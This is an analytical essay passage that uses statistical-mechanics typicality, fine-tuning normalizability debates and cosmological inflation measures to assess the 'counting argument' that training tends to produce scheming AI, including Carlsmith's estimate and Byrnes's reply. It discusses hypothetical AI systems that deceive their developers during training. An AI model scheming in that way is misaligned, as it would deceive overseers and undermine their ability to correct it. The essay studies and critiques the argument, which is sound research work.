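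Frigg and Werndl's evidence that the property survives comes from computer simulations, many in one or two dimensions, and they acknowledge that it is not proof. Most of these studies also found an energy threshold below which the motion no longer appeared epsilon-ergodic. They reply that such low energies belong to solids, not gases, and add that simulations may be unable to distinguish a system that never reaches equilibrium from one that does so extremely slowly.

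The choice of class matters more here than the topology. It is reasonable to ignore other possible laws because chemists and physicists have measured how real molecules interact. Filomeno's *Typicality of Dynamics and Laws of Nature* describes a broader family of explanations in physics with the same structure, in which a stable pattern appears under most possible dynamics. Each explanation needs a defensible class of dynamics and a defensible sense of "most".

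Lazarovici and Reichert reject epsilon-ergodicity as useless for its intended purpose. One serious problem is that the exceptional region could contain the entire starting macrostate. With a million molecules, the macrostate in which all of them are on the left has a share of about 10<sup>−301,030</sup>. An exceptional region whose share, ε, is one in a billion would be about 10<sup>301,021</sup> times larger. Frigg and Werndl do divide ε by the size of the starting macrostate, and they expect the result to be small because ε is small. But it would be small only if ε were far below 10<sup>−301,030</sup>, which no simulation could establish. A statement about nearly all microstates may therefore imply nothing about the very unusual ones in which the process begins.

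Ergodicity also concerns the long run and does not imply that a gas will spread within any particular time. Frigg and Werndl accept this and separately require that the gas spread at the right speed.

Werndl and Frigg later reversed the direction of the argument. *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (2023) defines equilibrium by behaviour, as the macrostate in which most starting points spend most of their time, and proves that such a macrostate must be large. If at least 1 − ε of the starting points spend at least a fraction α of their time in it, it fills at least α(1 − ε) of the space. For instance, if 99% of starting points spend 99% of their time there, it fills at least 98% of the space. This follows because the motion preserves volume, so the average fraction of time spent in a region, taken over all starting points, equals the region's share of the space. The reverse inference,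 from large size to a long stay, fails in the world where nothing moves.

### The same count run backwards

Loschmidt's example of reversed velocities relies on a symmetry in the laws of motion, which allow the reverse of any motion they allow. This symmetry creates a problem for the count even when its forecasts are correct.

Suppose a gas at noon is halfway through spreading from the left side of a box, and only a very small share of the microstates in its macrostate, less than ε, are heading for lower entropy. The microstates can be grouped by whether they came from lower or higher entropy and which of the two they are heading for. Reversing every velocity turns a microstate that came from lower entropy and is heading for higher into one that came from higher entropy and is heading for lower. Reversal does not change volume, so these two groups have equal shares. Frigg uses this symmetry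 to derive the following shares.

| Entropy before | Entropy after | Share of the macrostate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | More than 1 − 2ε |
| Lower | Higher | Less than ε |
| Higher | Lower | Less than ε |
| Lower | Lower | Less than ε |

If ε is one in a million, more than 999,998 microstates in every million came from a more even gas. Someone who saw the half-spread gas at noon and relied on the count would correctly expect it to be more even a minute later. They would also wrongly conclude that it had been more even a minute earlier, when it was bunched up on the left. Microstates with this ordinary history make up less than a millionth of the volume.

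### The Past Hypothesis

David Albert's remedy is to add information about the past. The Past Hypothesis is the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. For a gas in a laboratory, the corresponding assumption is that an experimenter confined it to one side of the box. In either case, the count at a later time should include only microstates that fit the present macrostate and also developed from the earlier one. In symbols, the relevant set changes from

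M to M ∩ φ<sub>t</sub>(P)

where M is the present macrostate, P is the earlier low-entropy macrostate and φ<sub>t</sub>(P) is the set of microstates that P has turned into after a time t.

The new set is much smaller. Since the motion preserves volume, the microstates that began with a million molecules on the left still fill only one part in 10<sup>301,030</sup> of the energy surface, however evenly the gas has spread. They are a tiny minority even of the microstates that look like equilibrium. The restriction removes the false conclusion about the past, but someone still has to show that most microstates in the smaller set evolve toward higher entropy. Albert suggests that the abnormal microstates are scattered through each macrostate in tiny clusters, so restricting the set does not concentrate them. Frigg finds the idea interesting but argues that we could tell whether it is true only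 from the details of the motion.

Penrose estimated that the first state of the universe was special to one part in 10 to the power 10<sup>123</sup>, measured by volume of possible states. He took the highest entropy that the matter in the observable universe could have to be that of a single black hole, about 10<sup>123</sup> in units of Boltzmann's constant. Since entropy is the logarithm of volume, the corresponding volume is roughly 10 to the power 10<sup>123</sup>. The early universe had an entropy of perhaps 10<sup>88</sup> in the same units. Subtracting 10<sup>88</sup> from 10<sup>123</sup> makes almost no difference, so the estimate barely depends on the entropy the universe started with.

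The calculation applies Boltzmann's method far beyond gases in boxes. Boltzmann's count left out forces between particles, but Frigg points out that gravity makes matter clump. The philosopher John Earman went further in a paper whose title calls the Past Hypothesis "not even false". Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, someone who counted possible early universes, knowing nothing else, would have been almost certain that ours began close to equilibrium. Physicists accept the Past Hypothesis because of what it explains about the world they observe, even though the state it describes is extraordinarily rare.

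### How training moves through the possibilities

From here on, the comparison with AI is an inference from the debate about gases. Someone who counts goals has to explain why training would end up with one of the most numerous kinds of goal, and none of the explanations from physics transfers directly. Stochastic gradient descent starts from one set of parameters and takes a finite number of steps, each designed to improve the score. It does not move through all the high-reward networks, spending time in each region in proportion to its size.

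A network with a single parameter θ shows how much the path of training can matter, even when the count of perfect settings stays the same. Suppose the network's error is zero when θ is between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 100. The error rises to a ridge between 1 and 2, and it also rises as θ falls below 0. The longer stretch has 99% of the perfect settings. But if training starts between −10 and 0 and moves downhill in small steps, it will always stop at the near edge of the short stretch. If it starts just above 1.5, past the top of the ridge, it will end in the long one.

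Training does not preserve volume either, so even Werndl and Frigg's reversed argument does not apply. If nearly every run ended with one kind of goal, that would not show that most high-reward networks have goals of that kind. Even if most of the alternatives have dangerous goals, training may not produce one, and a long series of good results does not show that dangerous goals are rare among the alternatives.

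The share of random starts that lead to a schemer most closely matches what Lazarovici and Reichert count for a gas, and researchers could gather evidence about it by training many networks and examining them. A claim that most possible training methods produce schemers would instead resemble Frigg and Werndl's second count, and would need its own definition of "most" and a reason to care about methods that no developer uses. In either case, the measured biases of neural network training bear more directly on the conclusion than the number of possible goals does.

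The Los Alamos chain gives both sides reason for caution. Its designers wrote its equations and understood them completely, but still misjudged where the energy would go. Likewise, we can know the rule by which training updates a network without knowing which goals, if any, the finished network will have.

### What a count of goals is conditional on

Almost no setting of a large network's parameters would make it a schemer, because almost none would make it capable of anything. A randomly initialised network cannot plan, let alone deceive its developers. This looks like a strong reply to the counting argument, since the same reasoning that implies dangerous goals are numerous also implies that effective deception is rare.

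Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, grants in reply that a count is some evidence, other things equal, against a network being able to plan far ahead and deceive effectively. But anyone who asks what a powerful AI would want has already assumed that training produced those abilities despite the odds, so their rarity among all networks no longer matters. Physicists reason the same way when they take the universe's low-entropy beginning as given and stop treating it as improbable.

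Byrnes's point removes one objection but does not show that the AI would scheme. He also accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of danger if other reasons rule out scheming by an AI aware of its situation.

The conditions can change the answer enormously. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, 90 of a million equally weighted possible networks are schemers.

| Networks included | Total | Schemers | Share of schemers |
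|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 90 | 0.009% |
| Those that get high reward | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| Those that can also plan ahead | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Those that also know they are in training | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Those that the actual training method can also reach | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Every schemer must get high reward, plan ahead and know that it is in training. Excluding AIs that don't meet these conditions removes only non-schemers, so the share of schemers rises or stays the same. This share applies only if training produces a capable AI that understands its situation. Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% is conditional in a similar way. To get the chance that a particular training run produces a schemer, one would have to multiply the share by the chance that the run produces such an AI.

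Unlike the other conditions in the table, the last one can move the share of schemers in either direction. With other invented numbers, all five of the reachable networks could have been schemers, or none. This condition has the same role as the Past Hypothesis in the gas example. High reward, planning and awareness describe the finished network, much as a macrostate describes the gas at noon. The gas's present macrostate was not enough to recover its history, and a description of a network's abilities similarly leaves out how it acquired them. A network that learned to plan from human writing and then from a series of graded tasks may have quite different goals from one picked at random from all those that can plan equally well. Whether this difference makes scheming more or less likely depends on the training, and we can't tell which by counting the networks with those abilities.

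## Checking that the shares can add up to one

The million invented networks in the last table formed a finite list, so each share of them was a definite number. A gas in a box has infinitely many microstates, but they fill an energy surface of finite size. A constant of nature may have no such limit. If it could have taken any positive value, the range of possible values is infinitely long, and it is unclear what "most of them" would mean. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) used this difficulty in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* to challenge the claim that a universe suited to life is improbable. Philosophers call this the normalizability objection, and it applies to goals as well as constants.

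### Equal weights on an endless line

In *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Pruss (2003) explains the objection with an imaginary constant K. Its value is 12.4 in some system of units, and life is possible only if K lies between 8.0 and 20.2. If the laws of physics allowed only values between zero and a million, and nothing favoured one value over another, the chance of a life-permitting value would be 12.2 divided by 1,000,000, or about one in 82,000.

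Now remove the upper limit and cut the line into stretches of length one: from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. Treating all values alike means giving every stretch the same probability p, and the stretches together must have probability one:

p + p + p + … = 1

No value of p makes the shares add up to one. If p is zero, the sum is zero, and if p is positive, the sum is infinite. A uniform distribution therefore does not exist here, so learning more physics would not help anyone find one.

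The proof relies on countable additivity. Under this rule, when possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list of possibilities is infinite. Finite additivity is a weaker rule that requires this only for finite lists.

### When a wide range is as rare as a narrow one

An obvious response is to calculate the life-permitting share with an upper limit L, then let L grow. The share is 12.2/L, which shrinks towards zero, so life-permitting values may seem as improbable as possible.

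But every finite range makes up a zero share of an endless line. Suppose physicists had found that life was possible for any K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000. It would not be surprising that K fell inside such a wide range, yet the range's share of the line would still be zero. Physicists discovered that the actual range is narrow, but this makes no difference to the result. McGrew and colleagues call an argument from a very wide range a coarse-tuning argument. They think it is plainly bad, and that the fine-tuning argument is no better if it rests on the same calculation.

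Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, reached similar conclusions independently. They complain that the probability is too low, since a value of zero suggests that a life-permitting universe is impossible rather than improbable. A defender can reply that events of probability zero do happen. An infinitely sharp dart must land on some exact point of the board, although each point has probability zero. Colyvan and colleagues answer that the zero still causes trouble in Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence:

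P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E)

Here E is the evidence that the constants permit life and D is some explanation of it, such as a designer. If P(E) is zero, the right-hand side is undefined.

This goes too far, because the calculation with L gives only the probability of E by chance. Suppose someone gives D a prior probability of one in a billion and thinks that E would have a probability of one half if D were true. P(E) is then one in two billion, not zero, and since chance contributes nothing to it, P(D | E) is exactly one. So the zero makes the inference to a designer absurdly easy instead of blocking it. E would rule out chance in favor of any explanation with a little initial plausibility, even if the life-permitting range were ten billion units wide.

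### Accepting coarse tuning

Pruss accepts this consequence and defends coarse-tuning arguments. He imagines learning that a bomb will explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no bias towards any place. People on Earth would have no reason to worry. An explosion within a thousand miles of Earth is less than 10<sup>−44</sup> times as likely as one somewhere in the Andromeda Galaxy, and this comparison doesn't require a total for the whole universe. If the bomb then went off near Earth, people could reasonably suspect that someone had aimed it. Pruss thinks a constant in any finite life-permitting range should arouse the same suspicion.

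To fit such judgements into a theory of probability, he gives up countable additivity and keeps finite additivity. Every finite stretch of the line can then have probability zero while the whole line has probability one, since no finite number of such stretches covers the line. Some unbounded sets have probabilities in between. For example, the set of points in the first tenth of every unit stretch has probability 1/10.

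Pruss argues against relying on the intuition behind countable additivity, because it would equally support adding up probabilities over collections too large to list, such as all the points between 0 and 1. That stronger rule fails for an ordinary uniform distribution, which gives each of those points probability zero and the whole interval probability one. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) defends countable additivity on the ground that scientists constantly use results that depend on it, such as the laws of large numbers. Pruss replies that some of the statistical theorems scientists need, those that state how large the error can be, hold without it.

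Betting raises another difficulty. Imagine a lottery that has every positive whole number as a ticket, all equally likely to win. (Such a lottery is named after Bruno de Finetti, who proposed relaxing countable additivity to finite additivity, as *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) recounts.) Put the tickets into groups, each with one odd number and nine even ones. The first group has 1 and the even numbers from 2 to 18, the second has 3 and the even numbers from 20 to 36, and so on. Every ticket belongs to exactly one group. Someone who learned which group contained the winner, whichever group it was, would think it 90% likely that the winner was even. But one can also group the tickets with nine odd numbers to each even one, and someone who then learned the winning group would think an even winner only 10% likely.

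Suppose a player accepts any bet that would look good whatever she learned. Considering the first grouping, she agrees to win $1 if the number is even and lose $4 if it is odd. Considering the other grouping, she agrees to the reverse, so she is certain to lose $3 overall. Pruss uses a similar principle when he argues that it is rational to bet against an explosion near Earth, but his player learns only whether the bomb will explode within 10<sup>100</sup> miles. The principle is safe with two possible answers but can fail with infinitely many, so someone who drops countable additivity cannot freely reason from the parts of an infinite space to the whole.

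*Measure and Probability in Cosmology* (2012) makes the same point with the probability that an integer is even. When the total measure is infinite, one can get any answer by choosing a suitable sequence of growing finite sets. Cosmologists ran into this problem when calculating the probability that the early universe went through a long burst of very rapid expansion. Two seemingly natural cut-offs gave answers close to zero and close to one.

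Another possible solution is to give each unit stretch an infinitesimal probability i, which is positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Pruss reports an objection from Timothy McGrew. The whole line would then have probability i + i + i + …, but cutting it into stretches of length two would give 2i + 2i + 2i + …, which is twice as much. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, still counts infinitesimals among the defender's options. Theories that use infinitesimals can avoid McGrew's contradiction only by using a different rule for infinite sums. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) also departs from the standard rules, with new axioms designed to allow uniformity over infinite sets.

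### Limits from knowledge and from physics

In *The Teleological Argument* (2009), Robin Collins keeps the standard rules of probability but limits the range to values for which physicists can tell whether life would be possible. If they could judge every value of K up to 1,000, the life-permitting share would be 1.22%. But this figure depends on the state of physics. If better methods extended the range to a million and physicists found no new life-permitting values, the share would fall to 0.00122%, even though the universe had not changed.

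Colyvan and colleagues criticize a similar restriction by the philosopher John Leslie. Leslie argued that if a bullet hits a lone fly in a large empty area, the hit suggests a marksman, even if flies cover the wall further away. Colyvan and colleagues ask how large this "local area" is. If it is too small, the life-permitting share is no longer small, and if it is infinite, the share is zero, so the choice of area itself seems to need fine-tuning. This is a strong objection to a boundary that somebody picks for the result it gives. Collins's boundary is less arbitrary, since what physicists can assess doesn't depend on what he hopes to prove. But with this boundary, his percentages describe people's evidence rather than how universes come about.

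Barnes (2017) replies in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* that the problem affects every theory with adjustable constants. To test such a theory, physicists need to know how probable it makes their data. In the simplest case, a constant is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width R, and the data fit only a part of width Δ, so the theory gives the data a probability of Δ/R. If R were infinite, no measurement could test the theory, whether or not the test had anything to do with life.

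Barnes looks to physics for the limits, and for masses and energies he uses the Planck scale. A rough calculation implies that a single particle as heavy as the Planck mass, about 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> kilograms, would be a black hole, and physicists have no theory they can trust beyond that point. If he spreads probability evenly up to this scale, the chance of a life-permitting value is around 10<sup>−33</sup> for the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and 10<sup>−90</sup> for the energy of empty space. Other constants have no units. Some of those may have no upper limit, but physicists commonly expect them to be fairly close to one. A distribution that favours such values can cover an infinite range and still add up to one.

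Colyvan and colleagues had allowed that physical limits might make the argument work for some constants, but they also wanted an independent reason for the shape of the distribution. Without such a reason, they argued, the fact that the constants permit life is at least as good evidence for a distribution concentrated on life-permitting values as for a designer. Barnes answers that every test of a theory needs some distribution, and that it only has to express ignorance honestly. But even a uniform distribution expresses more than ignorance. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), drawing on the philosopher John Norton, points out that anyone who adopts one must hold that the constant is three times as likely to lie in a given third of the range as in a given ninth.

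Barnes's reply works well against the objection that the probabilities cannot exist, but is less successful at showing that they are the right ones. This is because the Planck scale marks the point where current theories fail, and a later theory might allow values beyond it. Barnes would say that a constant has no possible values outside the theory that defines it. In that case, his tiny probabilities are conditional on current physics, so they are a reasonable basis for testing current physics but a weaker one for claims about all possible universes.

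One can also keep the infinite range and give up uniformity. Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, use the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that adds the least information to one's assumptions. For a positive quantity with a known average m, this is the exponential distribution, under which the probability of a value above x is e<sup>−x/m</sup>. Nobody knows the average for a constant of nature, so they choose the one that makes the life-permitting range as probable as possible. Applied to Pruss's constant, their method gives an average of about 13.2 and a probability of 33%, so K would not count as fine-tuned. If life required K to lie between 12.39 and 12.41, the highest possible probability would be about 0.06%. The method restores the difference between fine and coarse tuning, but only by assuming that the distribution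 has a finite average and an exponential shape.

### Infinitely many goals

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so applying their work to goals is an inference. Goals that someone could state in a finite text form an endless list: make one paperclip, make two paperclips, and so on. If each goal has the same probability, the probabilities add up to zero or infinity, as they did for K.

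Working down the list and keeping a tally doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose there are infinitely many safe goals and infinitely many dangerous ones. (Adding harmless details to one safe goal can produce infinitely many.) As with the lottery tickets, we can arrange all the goals in groups of nine dangerous goals and one safe one, or of nine safe goals and one dangerous one. Counting group by group gives 90% dangerous goals in the first arrangement and 10% in the second, although both contain every goal exactly once.

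Economists and computer scientists often describe goals with utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. With three outcomes, a utility function is a list of three numbers, or a point in a three-dimensional space with infinite volume. Suppose that a goal is safe if each of its three numbers is within some distance of the number that humans would assign. The safe region is then a cube of finite size. Its share of the space is zero whether the permitted distance is one unit or a trillion, so the share doesn't measure how hard the safe region is to hit. Calling safe goals a "vanishing fraction" on this basis is a coarse-tuning argument.

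With infinitely many outcomes, the space has infinitely many dimensions and no counterpart of ordinary volume. Curiel's *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) argues that similar problems undermine most of the usual estimates of how likely various kinds of universe are. Penrose met this difficulty when estimating how special the early universe was. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues describe how he used ideas from quantum theory to make the volumes finite and treated the remaining problems as technicalities. Someone counting possible AI goals has no such theory to use.

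### Three ways to get a finite total

One fix is to rescale the utilities. An agent's choices stay the same if we add a constant to all its utilities or multiply them all by a positive number, so we can set its worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Take three outcomes: humans flourish, nothing changes, or paperclips cover the Earth. There are six possible orders of preference, and in each the middle outcome can have any utility from 0 to 1. The utility functions therefore fill six lines of length one, for a total length of six. Flourishing ranks first in two of the six orders, so its share is one third.

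This share exists, but it depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we replace the paperclip outcome with 98 outcomes in which different objects cover the Earth, there are 100 outcomes, and flourishing comes first in only 1% of utility functions. In general, under this measure, the share of utility functions that put a safe outcome first is the share of listed outcomes that are safe, so we learn nothing from counting goals that we couldn't learn from counting the outcomes on the list. As the list grows, the share that puts any particular outcome first shrinks towards zero, whether that outcome is a world of paperclips or a world of flourishing humans.

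Another repair is to give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. Write each goal as a string of 0s and 1s, chosen so that no string is the beginning of another, and halve the weight for every digit. The strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on then have weights

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1

Suppose only the goal with the string 10 is safe. There are then infinitely many dangerous goals and one safe one, but the dangerous goals have only 75% of the weight. The first seven goals together have over 99% of it. Under any weighting of an infinite list that has a finite total, some finite number of goals must carry at least 99% of the weight. The infinite number of strange goals therefore does not by itself make a dangerous goal probable.

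A goal's description length, and therefore its weight, depends on the language. If the safe goal's description were the string 0, dangerous goals would have 50% of the weight, and if it were ten digits long, they would have 99.9%. Length is also ambiguous in English, where a full account of what people value might take many volumes but "do what these people would want" takes six words. The meaning of the short version depends on facts about people that it leaves out. Someone who proposes this weighting has to choose a language and explain why training would favour goals that are short in it.

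The remaining fix is to count a network's parameter settings, which Carlsmith noted are finite. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. It has nine settings. Two of them leave the input unchanged, two reverse its sign, and five turn it into zero. The three behaviours have shares of 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9, which add up to one. A real network with ten billion parameters, each stored in 16 binary digits, has about 10 to the power 48 billion settings, but the shares of its behaviours still add up to one.

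Here the shares depend partly on how computers store numbers. In one common 16-bit format, about half of a parameter's possible values lie between −1 and 1, although the largest are above 10<sup>38</sup>. Counting every setting equally therefore gives small numbers great weight because of an engineering decision. It also doesn't solve the hardest problem, since nobody can yet say which goal, if any, each setting of a large network would produce.

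Without a weighting, the claim that most possible goals are dangerous is therefore too indefinite to be true or false, and the normalizability objection defeats it. The objection need not apply to Carlsmith's strict counting argument, because the settings of an actual network that get high reward form a finite set, and some definite share of them are schemers. Nor does it apply to a claim such as "dangerous goals have 99.9% of the weight when each binary digit in this language halves it". A critic of that claim would have to argue instead that the weighting is unrelated to how training selects goals.

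## Checking whether another measure reverses the answer

If a weighting of goals has a finite total, it gives dangerous goals a definite share, but another weighting may give them a different share. The change was small in the car journey example. But in cosmology, two reasonable ways of using a single measure have produced probabilities close to 1 and close to 10<sup>−78</sup> for the same event.

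### Three ways to draw a chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about the word "random". An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| Way of drawing the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
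|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point lands on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | The point lies on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | The point lies inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

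Each method spreads probability evenly over something different, and the puzzle does not specify which method to use. Specifying a physical process can settle the choice. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that long straws thrown from a distance should give a probability of 1/2, because the answer should not depend on exactly where the circle lies, and he reported an experiment that matched this result.

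In May 2026 a writer on an AI safety forum used Bertrand's puzzle against goal counting. The writer argued that future AIs will be very complicated, and that sorting them by goal is like sorting chords by midpoint, or like drawing the globe on a Mercator map, which makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The writer accepted our ignorance about AI goals as a reason for uncertainty, but not for confidence in disaster.

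The three methods disagree much more about rare chords than their answers of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 suggest. The share of chords that pass within a thousandth of a radius of the centre is one in 1,000 if we pick points along a radius, about one in 1,600 if we join points on the circle, and one in a million if we pick midpoints. Goal counters think of safe goals as a small target of this kind, so two measures could roughly agree about ordinary questions and still disagree greatly about the share of goals that are safe.

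### The probability of cosmic inflation

Many cosmologists believe that the universe expanded extremely rapidly during part of its first fraction of a second, in a burst called inflation. They measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by e, about 2.7. Realistic models need at least roughly 60 e-folds, which multiply distances by about 10<sup>26</sup>. Inflation would explain why the universe looks almost the same in every direction and why space is so nearly flat, even if the universe did not begin that way. But if inflation needed a very special beginning, it would only replace one improbable starting point with another. Cosmologists have therefore tried to calculate what share of possible universes would inflate.

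The simplest model has a single field in a universe that is flat and the same everywhere. The field behaves like a ball rolling in a bowl, with the expansion of space acting as friction. If the ball starts high on the side, friction makes it roll slowly, and the field's energy drives inflation until the ball nears the bottom. In the units cosmologists use, a field that starts at the value φ produces about φ²/4 e-folds. Sixty e-folds therefore require a starting value at least 15.5 above or below zero.

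In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart extended the Liouville measure to whole histories of such universes. They wanted a measure that depended only on the laws of motion, not on anyone's choice of time or variables, and that added nothing to the theory. To count each history once, they compared universes at the moment when the expansion rate reaches some chosen value H. (In a flat universe the rate only falls, so each history passes that value once.) Apart from a constant, the measure for the simplest model is

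√(6H² − m²φ²) × a² da dφ

where m is the mass of the field and a is the size of the universe.

At a given expansion rate H, φ can range only from −√6 H/m to √6 H/m, but the size a has no upper limit, so the total measure is infinite. At first the measure seemed to favour inflation, but Hawking and Don Page then found that the universes that inflate and those that do not usually both have infinite measure. Neither group then has a definite share of the total, so the measure alone could not determine whether inflation was probable.

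### One measure, two answers

One way to remove the infinity is to ignore universes above some maximum size and calculate the share of the rest that inflates. The choice of maximum seems harmless, because in a flat universe multiplying every distance by the same number changes nothing observable and has no effect on the field. One can also check that the maximum does not affect the answer. But universes grow, so one also has to decide when to apply the limit.

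Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam applied the measure at a very early time in the universe's history. With the values they chose for m and H, the field could lie anywhere between about −471,000 and 471,000, and only starting values within about 15.5 of zero would produce fewer than 60 e-folds of inflation. The probability of at least 60 e-folds was therefore about 0.99996.

Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, applied the limit near the end of inflation instead. They found that the probability of N e-folds is smaller by a factor of about e<sup>−3N</sup>, which for 60 e-folds is e<sup>−180</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>−78</sup>. They explained that when a universe is traced backwards in time, any small departure from the inflating path grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, per e-fold. A universe that has just had 60 e-folds must therefore be extremely close to that path,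 and very few of the possible late states are.

Joshua Schiffrin and Robert Wald, in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, obtained both answers from the same measure and traced the difference to when the size limit is applied. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 99 of every 100 universes inflate, and their volume grows 1,000 times as much as that of the others. The measure gives equal weight to equal ranges of volume. If the limit applies before inflation, both groups can fill the whole permitted range. If the same limit applies afterwards, inflating universes count only if they began below a thousandth of the limit.

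| When the size limit applies | Weight of universes that inflate | Weight of the others | Share that inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inflation | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| After inflation | 0.099 | 1 | 9% |

In the real calculation, 60 e-folds multiply volume by e<sup>180</sup> rather than by 1,000. The two limits keep different sets of universes, but each set of histories has the same size in both calculations, so Liouville's theorem still holds.

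Other researchers explain the disagreement by how histories bunch together. *On the measure problem in slow roll inflation and loop quantum cosmology* (2010) describes inflating histories as funnelled into a small region of the later states, so an even spread over those states gives them very little weight. *Measures in Mutlifield Inflation* (2016) adds that an even spread at an early time becomes very uneven later, concentrated on field values that fit what astronomers observe. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) made the total finite in another way and found a probability that was not exponentially small but depended on the cut-off.

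Gibbons and Turok knew that an early limit could make most universes inflate, but they preferred a late one for two reasons. Their late result hardly changes with the details of the cut-off, whereas an early result can depend on them strongly. They also saw no reason to decide which universes count as different by looking at the earliest moments rather than at today. The stability is a real advantage, but the second reason is less convincing, because what observers can distinguish now has no obvious bearing on how often each kind of universe occurs.

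Gibbons and Turok openly used the principle of indifference, called their measure an unbiased estimate of ignorance, and said they had no argument that it was unique or even physically relevant. They did not claim to have found the true frequency of inflating universes. They concluded that inflation needs some further explanation of how it began. That conclusion is more modest than the one a reader might draw from the number 10<sup>−78</sup>, but it also depends on applying the limit late.

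### Letting a theory choose the moment

In *Probability of Inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology*, Ashtekar and Sloan (2011) looked for a physically distinguished time at which to compare possible histories of the universe. Loop quantum cosmology applies one proposed quantum theory of gravity to simple models of the universe. In these models the universe contracts to an enormous but finite density and then bounces, so there is no big bang at which the density becomes infinite. Every history has exactly one bounce, which makes the bounce a natural time to compare them. General relativity without these quantum effects has no such time, because the comparison would have to be made at the big bang, where the equations break down.

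In an earlier letter, *Loop quantum cosmology and slow roll inflation* (2009), Ashtekar and Sloan had found a probability above 0.99999 for at least 68 e-folds of inflation. Even the remaining universes had at least 6.1 e-folds, which has a probability of about one in 100 million under Gibbons and Turok's formula. In the longer paper, they found a probability above 0.999997 that a history includes the particular kind of inflation that fits seven years of data from the WMAP satellite, which mapped the oldest light in the universe.

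Other physicists had already reached the opposite conclusion within loop quantum cosmology. *On the Onset of Inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology* used a measure similar to Gibbons and Turok's and found successful inflation highly improbable. *The probability of inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology* (2007) reported a similar result and warned that the choice of measure could vastly change the answer. So the quantum theory did not settle the question by itself. Ashtekar and Sloan's result requires both the bounce and the assumption that the weights are even at the bounce.

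Ashtekar and Sloan treat such probabilities as bare estimates that further physics should improve. They still consider a very high or very low estimate useful, because it would take a great deal from a deeper theory to change it. In this dispute, however, even extreme estimates changed greatly with the measure. The gas example gave a bound on how far another measure can change a share. Here, that bound requires the density ratio between the early and late weightings to reach at least about 10<sup>78</sup>. Sixty e-folds of ordinary expansion produce a ratio of that size.

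### Measures that a tested theory supplies

The early limit is more attractive if we want to know how universes come about, since early states lead to later ones. But that doesn't justify treating the states at that moment as equally probable. Schiffrin and Wald explain that for a gas, physicists can wait until the molecules have collided and crossed the box many times. By then the gas has in effect lost all trace of how it started, so phase-space volume is a good guide to what an observer will find. They insist that the justification comes from the motion of the molecules, because nothing can be derived from ignorance.

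The universe has not had enough time for this, because its largest structures take roughly the present age of the universe to change and so still depend on how they began. Schiffrin and Wald conclude that using the Liouville measure in cosmology means assuming that the universe's starting state was drawn at random from that measure. Curiel likewise says that the measure has no known physical justification in cosmology.

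Both answers about inflation also consider only perfectly even universes, which have a share of zero among all the possibilities. Schiffrin and Wald compare this to judging the sizes of regions of a plane from a single line. If the line runs through a yellow region for nine centimetres and a red one for one centimetre, yellow covers 90% of the line. But if the yellow region is only a millimetre wide and the red one is ten centimetres wide, yellow covers about 8% of the area. A count within a simplified model can therefore give the wrong majority even when the measure is right for the full set of possibilities.

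*The New Cosmology* (Petersen, 2026), a journal editorial, summarises an article by the philosopher of physics Christopher Smeenk. Smeenk argues that people who make fine-tuning arguments have often been naive about what could have been different, especially in the universe's initial state. In his view, physicists can trust a probability when it follows from a well-understood part of a theory that has passed tests. Statistical mechanics meets this standard, since physicists have models of how gases approach equilibrium and have tested the models' predictions. Nobody has comparable support for an even spread over possible constants of nature. Even the list of possibilities may be wrong, because general relativity allows beginnings that the rest of physics may rule out.

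Defenders of fine-tuning arguments can accept much of this and still think that the universe needs explaining. Lewis, Barnes and Goff (2025) write in *Cosmological fine-tuning* that research in recent decades has made clear the effects of slightly different physics. Smeenk denies that the dependence of complex structures on the constants supplies a probability, though he does not deny the dependence itself. *New Peer-Reviewed Paper Defends Cosmic Fine-Tuning Argument* (2026) reports Fumagalli's contrary view that physics suited to life is much more probable if something other than chance explains it, such as design, a multiverse or an undiscovered principle. According to Petersen, the theologian and astrophysicist Rodney Holder also thinks that fine-tuning demands an explanation, and would still ask why a deeper theory holds if it fixed the constants.

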